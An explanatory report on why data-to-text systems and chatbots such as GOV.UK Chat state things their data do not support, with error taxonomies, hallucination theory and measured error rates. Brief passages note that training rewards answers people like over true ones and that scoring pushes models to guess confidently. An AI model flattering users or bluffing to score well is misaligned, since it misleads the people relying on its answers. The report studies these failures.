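# Can generated reports and chatbots be trusted to state real data accurately?

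## What counts as a false or misleading statement about data?

Natural language generation (NLG) is the use of computers to produce ordinary text from data or other text. The field is much older than the chatbots that made it famous. The first system to write weather forecasts automatically went into operational use in 1992, according to Ehud Reiter's *Natural Language Generation* (2024). Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, has worked on NLG systems since 1990 and co-founded a company that became part of Arria, which sells them.

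Organisations now use two main kinds of system to generate text for readers. One is the data-to-text system, which turns structured data, such as a table of results, into a written report. Weather services, sports publishers, finance departments and hospitals have used such systems. In 2014 Arria built a forecast generator for the UK Met Office that was meant to cover 5,000 places, a number human forecasters would struggle to cover. The other is the customer-facing chatbot, which answers questions from an organisation's documents or records. GOV.UK Chat, which the British government launched in its app in May 2026, draws on about 80,000 pages of official guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

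What counts as an error differs between generated reports and chatbots because chatbots answer users' questions. The designers of a weather report decide what it includes, but a chatbot's answer can fail just by omitting what the user wanted to know.

### How a system arrives at a sentence

A rule-based system fills in hand-written templates or follows hand-written rules, all of which a developer can read and change. The simplest template is a sentence with blanks. Slides from Charles University show one with blanks for a name, a type of venue and an area, which produces "Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area." The Met Office forecasts needed more steps, and Reiter explains them in five stages, using the phrase "Staying dry" from a forecast for Heathrow. Rules first searched the numbers for patterns and found that the chance of precipitation stayed under 5% for the whole period. Other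 rules interpreted that pattern as a dry day, which is what the general public cares about (a pilot would want wind speeds at altitude). The system then chose and ordered the points, using "but" to contrast the dry weather with the thickening cloud. Next it chose the wording, "staying dry", and finally it applied rules of grammar, such as capitalising the S at the start of the sentence.

A large language model (LLM) has no such list. Its developers train it on a great deal of text to predict the next word, then train it further to answer requests. When given a table and told to describe it, the model generates the report word by word, each a likely continuation of everything before it, including the table. Reiter points out that choices about patterns, emphasis and phrasing still occur, but they are hidden inside a neural network. In *LLMs and Data-to-text*, he reports giving ChatGPT some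 made-up figures for wind, precipitation and temperature in 2023. The summary ended "It appears to be a sunny day", although the figures contained nothing about sun or cloud. That model is long out of date, but its error is a clear example of a statement the data don't support.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first fetches documents or records relevant to the question, and the model then answers from them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes one such system. The software splits guidance pages into sections and keeps their headings. It matches the user's question to sections by meaning rather than exact wording, and ranks current and relevant documents higher. An LLM from Anthropic receives the chosen sections, with instructions to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance, and a filter then checks the answer before it is sent. The model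 still writes its answer by next-word prediction, so better source material and an instruction to keep to it don't guarantee that it will.

### Faithful or true

A text is faithful if it agrees with the system's input, and accurate in the real-world sense if it agrees with the facts, whatever the input. Faithful texts are usually accurate too, but Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, give an example where the two differ. Suppose a basketball database records whether each game was home or away but not where it was played, and a report says a Memphis Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis. The statement is unfaithful because nothing in the data establishes the location, though it is nearly always true. The league stages a few games elsewhere, and for one of those the same sentence, generated from the same data, would be false.

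Conversely, a report can be faithful to its data and still be wrong, which ought to worry any organisation with untidy records. If a clerk enters a balance of £1,500 as £5,100, a faithful report will give £5,100. Thomson and colleagues trace all factual errors in rule-based systems to either bugs in the code or, as here, errors in the source data.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an LLM will usually repeat a wrong figure from a database rather than use its general knowledge to catch the mistake. The researchers took facts of local Czech and Slovak interest, made false versions by swapping in other names, places and dates, and had nine models put both versions into sentences. Another LLM, whose scores the researchers had checked against human ones, rated how faithful the sentences were to the input on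 a scale from 1 to 5. False inputs scored on average only 0.05 lower than true ones. The facts were obscure, so the models may often have missed the errors; even the best model could sort true, false and fictional inputs correctly only 54% of the time. However, the largest models also reproduced inputs they had themselves classed as false about as faithfully (4.92) as those they had classed as true (4.94). Among the exceptions, one model was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the true year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly, which made its output accurate but unfaithful to the input.

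Thomson and colleagues judge a statement by whether it is true in the real world, rather than whether the system's input data supports it, for three reasons. First, good reports contain inferences that are very likely but not certain, and a strict test against the data would penalise them all, though the researchers accept that a medical report might add "probably" to such inferences. Second, people who know the sport can check what happened more easily than they can check what data the system had. Third, when a system draws on databases, free text and the internet, its input is almost impossible to specify.

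This seems right for readers, who have to act on the facts. Faithfulness is a better guide for developers, who need to know whether to repair the generator or the database. The choice also has the odd consequence that a lucky guess is not an error, which Thomson and Reiter (2020) accept openly in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. One basketball system named the next opponent without any information about future fixtures, and they would not have counted this as an error if the guess had been correct. A publisher might be stricter, since a system that guesses fixtures will sometimes be wrong.

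The Government Digital Service has separate criteria for "groundedness" and "factual accuracy" in its chatbot's answers. An answer is grounded if it strictly follows the retrieved content, and factually accurate if every fact in it agrees with GOV.UK sources. If a guidance page is out of date, an answer can satisfy both criteria and still misstate the law.

The popular term "hallucination" can refer to a failure to meet either standard. The Charles University slides use it for output with no grounding in the input, while the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) uses it for incorrect information presented as fact. The lucky guess about the fixture is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second, so a hallucination rate means little unless you know which definition was used.

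### Six kinds of error

Thomson and Reiter devised their scheme for basketball summaries written by neural systems, which were trained on game statistics paired with human-written reports. People who know the game mark the exact words that are wrong, a practice called span annotation, and give each marked span one of six labels. Name errors are incorrect people, places, organisations or days of the week. Number errors are incorrect figures, whether in digits or spelled out. A word error is any other incorrect word or phrase. A context error is wording that is literally true but leads the reader to a false conclusion. "Not checkable" covers statements that are impossible or too time-consuming to check, and "other" covers any remaining errors, such as nonsense. Thomson and Reiter had tried categories closer to linguistic theory, but some annotators struggled with them.

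To illustrate the scheme, they combined fragments of several systems' output into a short passage and simplified it slightly by hand. The passage describes a game in Phoenix in which the Memphis Grizzlies beat the Phoenix Suns 102–91. The winner and final score are correct, but much of the rest is wrong.

| Words in the passage | The facts | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Grizzlies' record of 5 wins and "2" losses | No losses | Number |
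| "Monday" | Wednesday | Name |
| "Talking Stick Resort Arena" | US Airways Center | Name |
| A "strong" first half for the Grizzlies | They did not play it well | Word |
| They "out-scored" the Suns in that half | The Suns scored more | Word |
| "59" points to "42" in that half | 46 to 52 | Number (two errors) |
| Marc Gasol "leading" the Grizzlies with 18 points | Mike Conley led them with 24 | Word |
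| "Isaiah Thomas added" 15 points | Thomas scored 15, for the Suns | Context |
| Thomas "averaging 19 points" for the season so far | Data sources give no average for that point in the season | Not checkable |
| The Suns' next game is "on the road" | It is at home | Word |
| Against the "Boston Celtics" | Against the Sacramento Kings | Name |

That makes twelve errors in five sentences, but they are not all independent. "Strong", "out-scored", 59 and 42 all follow from the false idea that Memphis did better in the first half. The facts also don't always determine an error's category. If a text credits Lou Williams with 30 points and six rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, an annotator can correct the name once or the numbers twice. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to prefer the reading with fewer errors. Any count of errors per text depends on conventions like this one.

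Number and name errors are the easy cases, and they look much the same in a chatbot as in a generated report. In June 2025, a WhatsApp user asked Meta's AI assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. The number was real, but it wasn't the train company's. The OECD records the incident under *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). If a chatbot gave Friday as the last day to file a claim when the deadline was Thursday, that would be a name error, because days of the week count as names.

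Word errors need more judgement. Reiter (2020), in *Accuracy Errors Go Beyond Getting Facts Wrong*, describes a summary in which the New York Knicks shot "a meager 36 percent" from long range. "Meager" has no exact threshold, but it is clearly wrong here, because the league average was 35% and the Knicks' opponents shot 25%. Experts disagreed about another sentence in the same summary, which credited the "frontcourt" of the Milwaukee Bucks with most of the damage. One marked it as an error. Another, who takes the frontcourt to mean three of the five players on court, thought it accurate but not very informative.

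A chatbot's false statement may be a wrong "no". The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the British public, asked GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot answered that none would be due, according to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). But British tax rules generally treat such a gift as if it were a sale at market value, so tax may well be due.

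Isaiah Thomas did score 15 points, so a checker who looks up the figure will find it correct. But the previous sentence is about Gasol leading the Grizzlies, so "added" suggests that Thomas was on the same team. Reiter (2022), in *Pragmatic correctness is a challenge for NLG*, explains this by the linguists' distinction between semantics, what a text explicitly communicates, and pragmatics, what readers infer from the text and its context. People assume that a sentence is related to the one before it. When Reiter's group generated clinical summaries of sick babies, doctors who read that a nurse had given morphine and that the baby's temperature had risen often inferred that the morphine had caused the rise. That inference could be false even if both statements were true. Copying sentences word for word from a sound source doesn't prevent this, because a sentence can suggest something different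 when placed next to different sentences.

A summary that singles out a player whom five teammates outscored suggests that the player was important. Reiter is unsure whether this counts as an accuracy error.

The consumer organisation Which? found a small context error in GOV.UK Chat. Asked whether a person starts paying tax on earning £12,570 a year, the chatbot answered no. This is correct, because tax applies only to income above that amount, but it could still mislead someone trying to work out when deductions will start to appear in their pay.

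Thomson and colleagues found that statements nobody can check were almost always false in neural output, probably because the systems had no data from which to make them. Typical examples concern a player's worries or ambitions. The annotation guidelines in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) give a simpler example, the word "popular" used when the data contain nothing about popularity. A bank's chatbot would make the same mistake if it called a savings account popular without evidence. The guidelines combine errors in names, numbers and words into a single category of incorrect facts, alongside "not checkable", "misleading" and "other". These labels resemble Thomson and Reiter's, but the underlying standard is faithfulness, because the guidelines define an incorrect fact as one that contradicts the data.

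The "Other" category covers odd errors, such as a sentence giving the Suns a 118–0 record in a playoff series. A chatbot equivalent might be Olive, the telephone assistant of the Australian supermarket Woolworths, which in February 2026 responded to callers' dates of birth by talking about its mother. The Sizzle's *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother* reports the company's explanation that a team member had written these false responses by hand several years earlier to make Olive more personal.

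### When leaving something out is an error

A 300-word report cannot convey 1,000 data points. Even a basketball box score lists about fifteen statistics per player, or 300 figures for twenty players, not counting team totals. Researchers often use small tests in which a system turns a few facts about a restaurant into a sentence, and any missing fact counts as an omission. That definition is useless for a real report, which has to leave out nearly all the data. Thomson and colleagues therefore treat the selection of content as a separate matter from accuracy.

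Selection can still go badly wrong. In a February 2026 post, *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter argues that an omission matters when the text needed the missing content to do its job. If a patient tells a doctor that they feel hot all the time and the summary leaves this out, the next doctor may misdiagnose them. Applying this test takes someone who knows the field, and the result also depends on the reader. In *"Lying" in computer-generated texts*, Van Deemter and Reiter discuss a system that reports on sick babies to friends and family. They argue that it probably should not tell a grandmother with a heart condition that the baby may die. Leaving this out of a report to the baby's doctor would be indefensible.

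Researchers have paid much less attention to omissions than to hallucinations. Reiter searched the papers from two leading conferences on language processing, ACL 2025 and EMNLP 2025. At ACL, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission"; at EMNLP, the figures were 64 and 1. The search would have missed papers that used terms such as "completeness" or "missing content" instead, but word choice alone can hardly explain such a large gap. In a copy of the field's archive from early 2024, the ratio was about five to one, so the neglect appears to have grown.

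Evaluations seem to be starting to account for omissions. Lin (2026), in *OmitEHR*, presents a method for detecting omissions in LLM summaries of medical records, and writes that evaluations now find them to be the most common failure in such summaries. The best-known medical evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of real consultations between physicians and specialists that counts harm from missing advice as well as from bad advice. In a later and larger version, summarised in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), AI recommendations carried potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. These proportions come from recommendations about patients and may not hold for reports on a table of figures, such as a sales summary, but they show that a text can be dangerous even when nothing in it is false.

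What a chatbot's answer must include depends partly on the user's question. The Government Digital Service, in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), does not rate an answer as accurate if it addresses only part of the question, and says that its inaccurate answers are often of this type. Which? received such an answer about rental income. It correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance but omitted that a landlord must choose between that allowance and deducting actual expenses. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes another example, from a test reported by The Times. GOV.UK Chat was asked what would happen to a parent's tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. It reportedly answered that the parent would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. Eligibility ends when expected adjusted net income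 exceeds £100,000. The conclusion may be right for a parent at exactly £100,000, but the answer did not mention the threshold, and one more pound of income would make the conclusion wrong.

Context errors and omissions overlap. LITRG told GOV.UK Chat about a £33,000 pension and asked whether the winter fuel payment had to be repaid. The answer began with an unqualified no. That is correct if the pension is the person's only income, but the charge depends on whether total taxable income is above a £35,000 threshold. Advice to check the threshold came further down, where a hurried reader might miss it. This could be classed as a misleading answer or as the omission of a condition. The same is true of the Thomas sentence, which adding "for the Suns" would have corrected.

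An annotator can underline an error such as "Isaiah Thomas added". But missing information leaves no words to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. A count of marked errors would therefore include the sentence about Thomas but not a report's failure to mention Conley's 24 points.

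## Why do these systems say things the data do not support?

When a rule-based system makes a false statement, its developers can usually find the rule or the record responsible. Reiter calls this a "precision" approach, because developers have complete control over the output and can test and audit it. He writes that such a system will never behave unpredictably, "assuming no software bugs". A false statement can come from a bug, from bad source data such as the mistyped £5,100 balance, or from a rule that works as intended but doesn't suit the data. *Intentional Inference for Insight Generation* (Onderková, 2026) lists ways in which Wikipedia tables break common assumptions about their structure, such as a single column that mixes kilograms, grams and pounds. A rule that picks the largest number in that column as the heaviest item would rank 900 grams above 2 kilograms.

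The rule would make the same mistake with every such table. Such errors can appear in thousands of reports, but a developer can reproduce them and correct them all at once by fixing the rule. An LLM has no equivalent line of code to fix, and the explanation for its errors starts with its training.

### Learning from reports that contain more than the data

According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the most basic cause of hallucination is the training objective, which rewards continuations of the text that are plausible rather than true. When a model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident.

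Models learn what is plausible from human writers, who know things that are not in the data. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, examined RotoWire, a collection of basketball statistics paired with journalists' reports of the games. Only about 60% of the reports' content could be traced to the statistics. Of the untraceable statements in a set of 30 reports, about 44% concerned history, such as career highs and recent results, and 21% concerned the teams' schedules. Another 15% described moments during the game, 15% were judgements, such as that a player carried the team, and 6% combined several players' figures.

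In a report of a Houston Rockets win, a journalist wrote that "Houston has won 2 straight games and 6 of their last 7". The data table paired with the report gives the team's season record, 18 wins and 5 losses, but not the order of those results. Training makes the model more likely to produce each word the journalist wrote, given the table and the preceding words. Since the table doesn't show where the 2 and the 6 came from, the model can learn only that reports often include a sentence like this with small numbers, so it writes similar sentences in its own reports.

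Wang gives an example of the result, generated for the same game. The Rockets, eight points down at half-time, supposedly "out-scored the Nuggets 59–42 to seal the victory on the road". But the table lists the Rockets as the home team. The numbers are also inconsistent if 59–42 is the second-half score, because the Rockets would then have won by nine points, and they won by 12.

To test whether the journalists' extra facts caused the errors, Wang removed most of them and retrained three existing systems, changing nothing else. The share of checkable facts that matched the table rose by an average of 2.7%, and in one system it rose from 74.8% to 79.9%. So the extra facts were part of the cause, but about a fifth of that system's checkable facts were still wrong.

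WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies paired with tables of facts, has the same problem as RotoWire. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) reports that 62% of its texts mention information that is not in the table. Human writers also leave out facts that are in the table, and models copy that habit too, according to *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation* (2020).

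These experiments used small models trained on matched pairs of tables and texts. Today's LLMs learn from far more varied writing, but the people who wrote it also knew more than any one table contains. Weather forecasts often mention sunshine because forecasters have data on it. That may be why ChatGPT added a "sunny day" to Reiter's figures, though one example isn't enough to establish the cause.

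Later training can add more errors. According to the physics textbook, developers train models to give answers people like, and people don't always like the truth. Organisations may also fine-tune a model, or continue its training on their own examples. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on 8,000 facts that the models already answered correctly and 8,000 that they did not. They then tested the models on other facts that the models had previously got right. The main test model's accuracy on these reached 93% while it was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed high.

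Fine-tuning may teach a model to answer even without grounds, or new facts may use up limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues tested these ideas with invented facts about either name-like words or random identifiers. Even a million facts about random identifiers did almost no damage to what the model already knew, whereas facts about name-like words did a great deal. After learning that a fictional place, "Bergadena", was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The main cause therefore seems to be interference between similar items. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on new product names might damage what it had learned about products with similar names.

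### Why perfect training text would still produce errors

Cleaner training text would help, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a model trained on perfect text would be prone to false statements. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

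Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible errors. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. If |E| is the number of plausible errors, the model labels an item valid when it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

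error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half the test, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the error at least twice as often as the test contains it. The model may also wrongly reject valid statements by giving them too little probability. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the missing probability goes elsewhere, and most of it goes to errors.

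The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of erroneous ones. For a birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are valid and the other 364 dates are wrong, so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| and the share of its own output above that threshold. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains about as often as the forecasts predict. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should be small after next-word training, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score. If δ is zero, a model that mislabelled 10% of a test on birthdays would make false statements at least 19.5% of the time.

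LLMs rarely misspell words but do invent dates, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples. No such pattern links a person's name to their birthday.

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a model's error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from next-word training should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. Counting the facts that appear once is a way to estimate how many the model hasn't seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the birthdays in a sample turn up only once, many more are probably missing from it. *Innovation* (2026), which restates an earlier version of the theory, calls this unseen share the "missing mass" and puts a calibrated model's hallucination rate at roughly that level.

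The full bound subtracts three corrections from the share of facts seen once: 2/|E|, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the 20% becomes 18% at 100 million examples and less than 8% at one million, so the rule of thumb needs a lot of data. The bound is also only a minimum, and actual rates can be higher. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in training text, which makes the minimum zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Books and articles are also mentioned repeatedly, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

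The explanation so far covers what a model can produce from memory. A customer's balance or last month's sales figures are normally not in the training text, so the model has to get them from its input. If the software doesn't supply them, the model lacks the information, just as it does with an unknown birthday.

### Why guessing pays

A model could say that it doesn't have the balance instead of inventing one. Developers do train models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% likely to be right therefore earns 0.6 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

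Now suppose that an error costs three points. The expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. In general, if the tester wants an answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t).

| Points lost for an error | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Expected score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
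| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

School exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main tests that developers already use and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model could guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. Of ten influential tests they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

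Two OpenAI models show how accuracy scores can mislead. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini had a lower accuracy score, with 16.0% right, but it got only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most of the questions. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered more often and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

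Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

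The arithmetic is sound, but the experiment does not show that test scores caused the models' guessing. Showing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Telling the models the penalty for errors also did not eliminate their overconfidence. When each error lost them three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to answer nothing. The researchers also concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. Someone asking a bank about an overdraft fee will not specify a penalty for mistakes, so the bank has to choose one.

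### What still goes wrong when the data are available

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces hallucination by letting the model answer from retrieved documents instead of memory. But Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about scoring applies to RAG systems too, since guessing still earns a better score than admitting uncertainty when a search finds nothing useful.

*RAG as a collapsed NLG pipeline* (Sivaprasad, Sundararajan and Howcroft, 2026) compares RAG with SumTime, a rule-based system that wrote marine weather forecasts, to find RAG's weak points. Like the Met Office system, SumTime worked in separate stages, one of which picked words such as "backing" and "veering" for changes of wind direction. In RAG, retrieval selects much of the content, the prompt influences both content and wording, and the LLM determines everything else as it generates the text. If SumTime wrote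 "backing" when the wind was veering, a developer could check the word-choice rules, but a wrong word from a RAG system might come from the retrieved text, the prompt or the model. The comparison is conceptual, and the researchers did not test it experimentally.

Retrieval can fail before the model writes anything. SumTime's rules selected data for one known purpose, whereas a RAG system converts its documents into numerical representations without knowing what anyone will ask. If nothing matches the question exactly, the software may return the closest passage, which may not contain the answer even if its relevance score is high. Suppose a customer asks what it costs to close a fixed-rate account early, but the bank has indexed only its page on variable-rate accounts. The software may well fetch that page because the two accounts' terms are worded so similarly. The model will then accurately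 report the terms of the wrong account. As Sivaprasad and colleagues point out, an LLM has no built-in mechanism for rejecting unsuitable content. Prompts also affect models differently, so an instruction that works with one model may work less well with its replacement.

A model may follow what it learned in training even when the prompt contains the right information. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asks whether he is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may choose Einstein because his name appears with special relativity so often in training text that the "not" has little effect. The researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, each including one fact that ruled out one of the pair. Eight versions of leading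 models had error rates ranging from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors were not due to missing knowledge, because the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The questions were designed to mislead the models, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models make such errors in ordinary use.

That result can be reconciled with Kochelka and colleagues' finding that models usually repeat false inputs faithfully. The facts in that study were obscure, and Hu and colleagues' theory predicts errors only where training has created a strong association. If the theory is right, a company's own sales figures are fairly safe from this kind of error, while a famous number that has recently changed, such as a tax threshold, is more at risk.

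A model can also take a figure from the wrong row or column. The kinds of table that Onderková describes make this mistake more likely. Some put a row of totals among the rows for individual players, some have their rows and columns swapped, and some contain smaller tables. But models can make mistakes with simple tables too. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of a generated text that reported a team's record as 18–4 when the data showed five losses.

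Totals, differences and percentages often aren't in the table, so the system has to calculate them. A model that writes down a total without working it out is again producing a likely number. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simpler task, counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. LLMs process text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. Getting a sum right may likewise depend on the system working it out, either in writing or by running code.

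Correct figures can still lead to a false conclusion if the reasoning depends on something not in the data. For example, a report that sales fell this year may rest on the assumption that the table covers the whole year, when nobody has entered December yet. Onderková argues that both people and models fill such gaps without saying so, and that more capable models may just make subtler assumptions. Her example of a misleading claim is "Alice has two cookies" when Bob also has two. The sentence is true, but it suggests that Alice is special.

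Finally, a model can build on its own mistakes. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that in training, the model predicts each word from text that a person wrote, but in use it continues from its own output, including any errors. In a conversation, earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a transfer costs £25 and the customer asks about three transfers, it will probably multiply correctly and answer £75, giving the customer a second wrong figure that is consistent with the first.

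### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that any LLM used as a general problem solver will sometimes hallucinate, however much it is improved. They define hallucination as a mismatch between a model's answers and a "ground truth" that assigns correct answers to questions. Proofs of this type number all the possible models and then construct a ground truth in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

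This is valid mathematics, but it reveals little about a sales report. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a slightly stronger version, in which every model fails on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of meeting such an input arbitrarily small. Both results can hold because infinitely many inputs may still be very rare. Infinitely many possible questions are more than a million words long, but no customer will ever ask one. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a problem in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault. Their proof doesn't show that any existing model has enough data.

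The other reply is that a system need not answer every question. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

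The example refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but its program would be useless for most of what people ask chatbots. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, makes precise the trade-off between avoiding errors and answering questions. A system that abstains on every question makes no errors, so it should be judged by how many questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly. In some areas of mathematics, that number has a limit. For any standard set of axioms for arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, no program that always gives a response can answer yes to every statement the axioms prove and no to every statement they disprove, even if it may abstain on all other statements.

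Imamura's theorem applies to any computer program, including a rule-based one, so it can't explain why LLMs make errors that rule-based systems don't. It also doesn't apply to subjects where a method exists for settling every question, such as arithmetic with only addition. Questions about a finite table, such as which region sold the most in March, are far simpler, and a program that interprets them correctly can look up the answers. False statements in reports on ordinary data are therefore not mathematically unavoidable.

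In practice, it is difficult to get a model to abstain on the right questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers do not always come from random guessing and that confident answers can be wrong. A model that chooses Einstein because of a strong association may show no sign of doubt. Better abstention would also do little about misleading wording, because under these theories, only wrong answers count as errors. "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" would not count as one, since he did score 15.

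## How often do reports written from data get the data wrong?

Researchers who measure errors in text written from data have found them in anywhere from under 1% to more than 80% of outputs. The figure depends on the model, the length of the text and how much the system has to work out. It also depends on who counts the errors and what they count as an error.

### Basketball reports before LLMs

Thomson and colleagues counted every kind of error in their scheme, including context errors such as "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", in 90 generated basketball reports of about 300 words each. Three neural systems, from 2017, 2019 and 2020, each produced 30 of the reports after training on RotoWire, the collection of game statistics and journalists' reports. Three people who knew basketball checked each report, and an error counted only if most of them agreed on it. Three people also checked each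 of 40 journalists' reports from RotoWire in almost the same way. The table gives the average number of errors per report.

| Kind of error | 2017 system | 2019 system | 2020 system | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 6.50 | 5.67 | 5.53 | 0.25 |
| Number | 10.33 | 7.50 | 4.67 | 0.93 |
| Word | 6.30 | 4.37 | 4.63 | 0.28 |
| Context | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| Other | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
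| Not checkable | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 3.25 |
| Total | 24.33 | 18.80 | 16.83 | 4.83 |
| Total without "not checkable" | 23.30 | 17.87 | 16.00 | 1.58 |

The best of the three systems made an error roughly every 19 words. Number errors fell by more than half between the 2017 and 2020 systems, but name errors fell only slightly and context errors became more common.

The last row is the fairest comparison with journalists because it leaves out statements the checkers could not verify. The checkers were told to look back no more than five games, so they could mark a claim about a player's whole season as "not checkable" even if it was true. Journalists made many such claims because they had first-hand information and knew the teams' history. The systems' uncheckable statements were nearly always false, so leaving them out makes the systems look slightly more accurate than they were. Even so,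 the best system made ten times as many errors as the journalists.

The journalists made 63 errors in 40 reports, which surprised the researchers, who had assumed the reports would be very high quality. One journalist gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34. Other journalists seem to have copied figures from a neighbouring row or column. Some errors were closer to differences of opinion, as when a journalist called the Pacers "desperate" although they had won half their games and had 19 left to play. If the errors were spread randomly across the reports, about 80% of the reports would contain at least one.

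### Fresh data and early open LLMs

The basketball systems had to learn from thousands of example reports, but an LLM can write a report from a plain instruction. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) measured how accurate such reports were. Models may have seen published tests during training, so the researchers wrote software that downloads new records from public sources. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they collected 100 test records for each of five tasks: forecasting the weather, describing a phone, reporting an ice hockey game, captioning a chart of health data, and describing facts from Wikidata, a public database.

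The researchers gave the records to three small open models, which anyone can download and run (versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr), and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They had already removed irrelevant fields and added missing units, and they instructed the models to add nothing to the data. Human annotators still found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the open models' texts, depending on the model. GPT-4, used as a second checker, found errors in 89% to 94% of them. GPT-3.5 did better, with errors in 60% to 75% of its texts.

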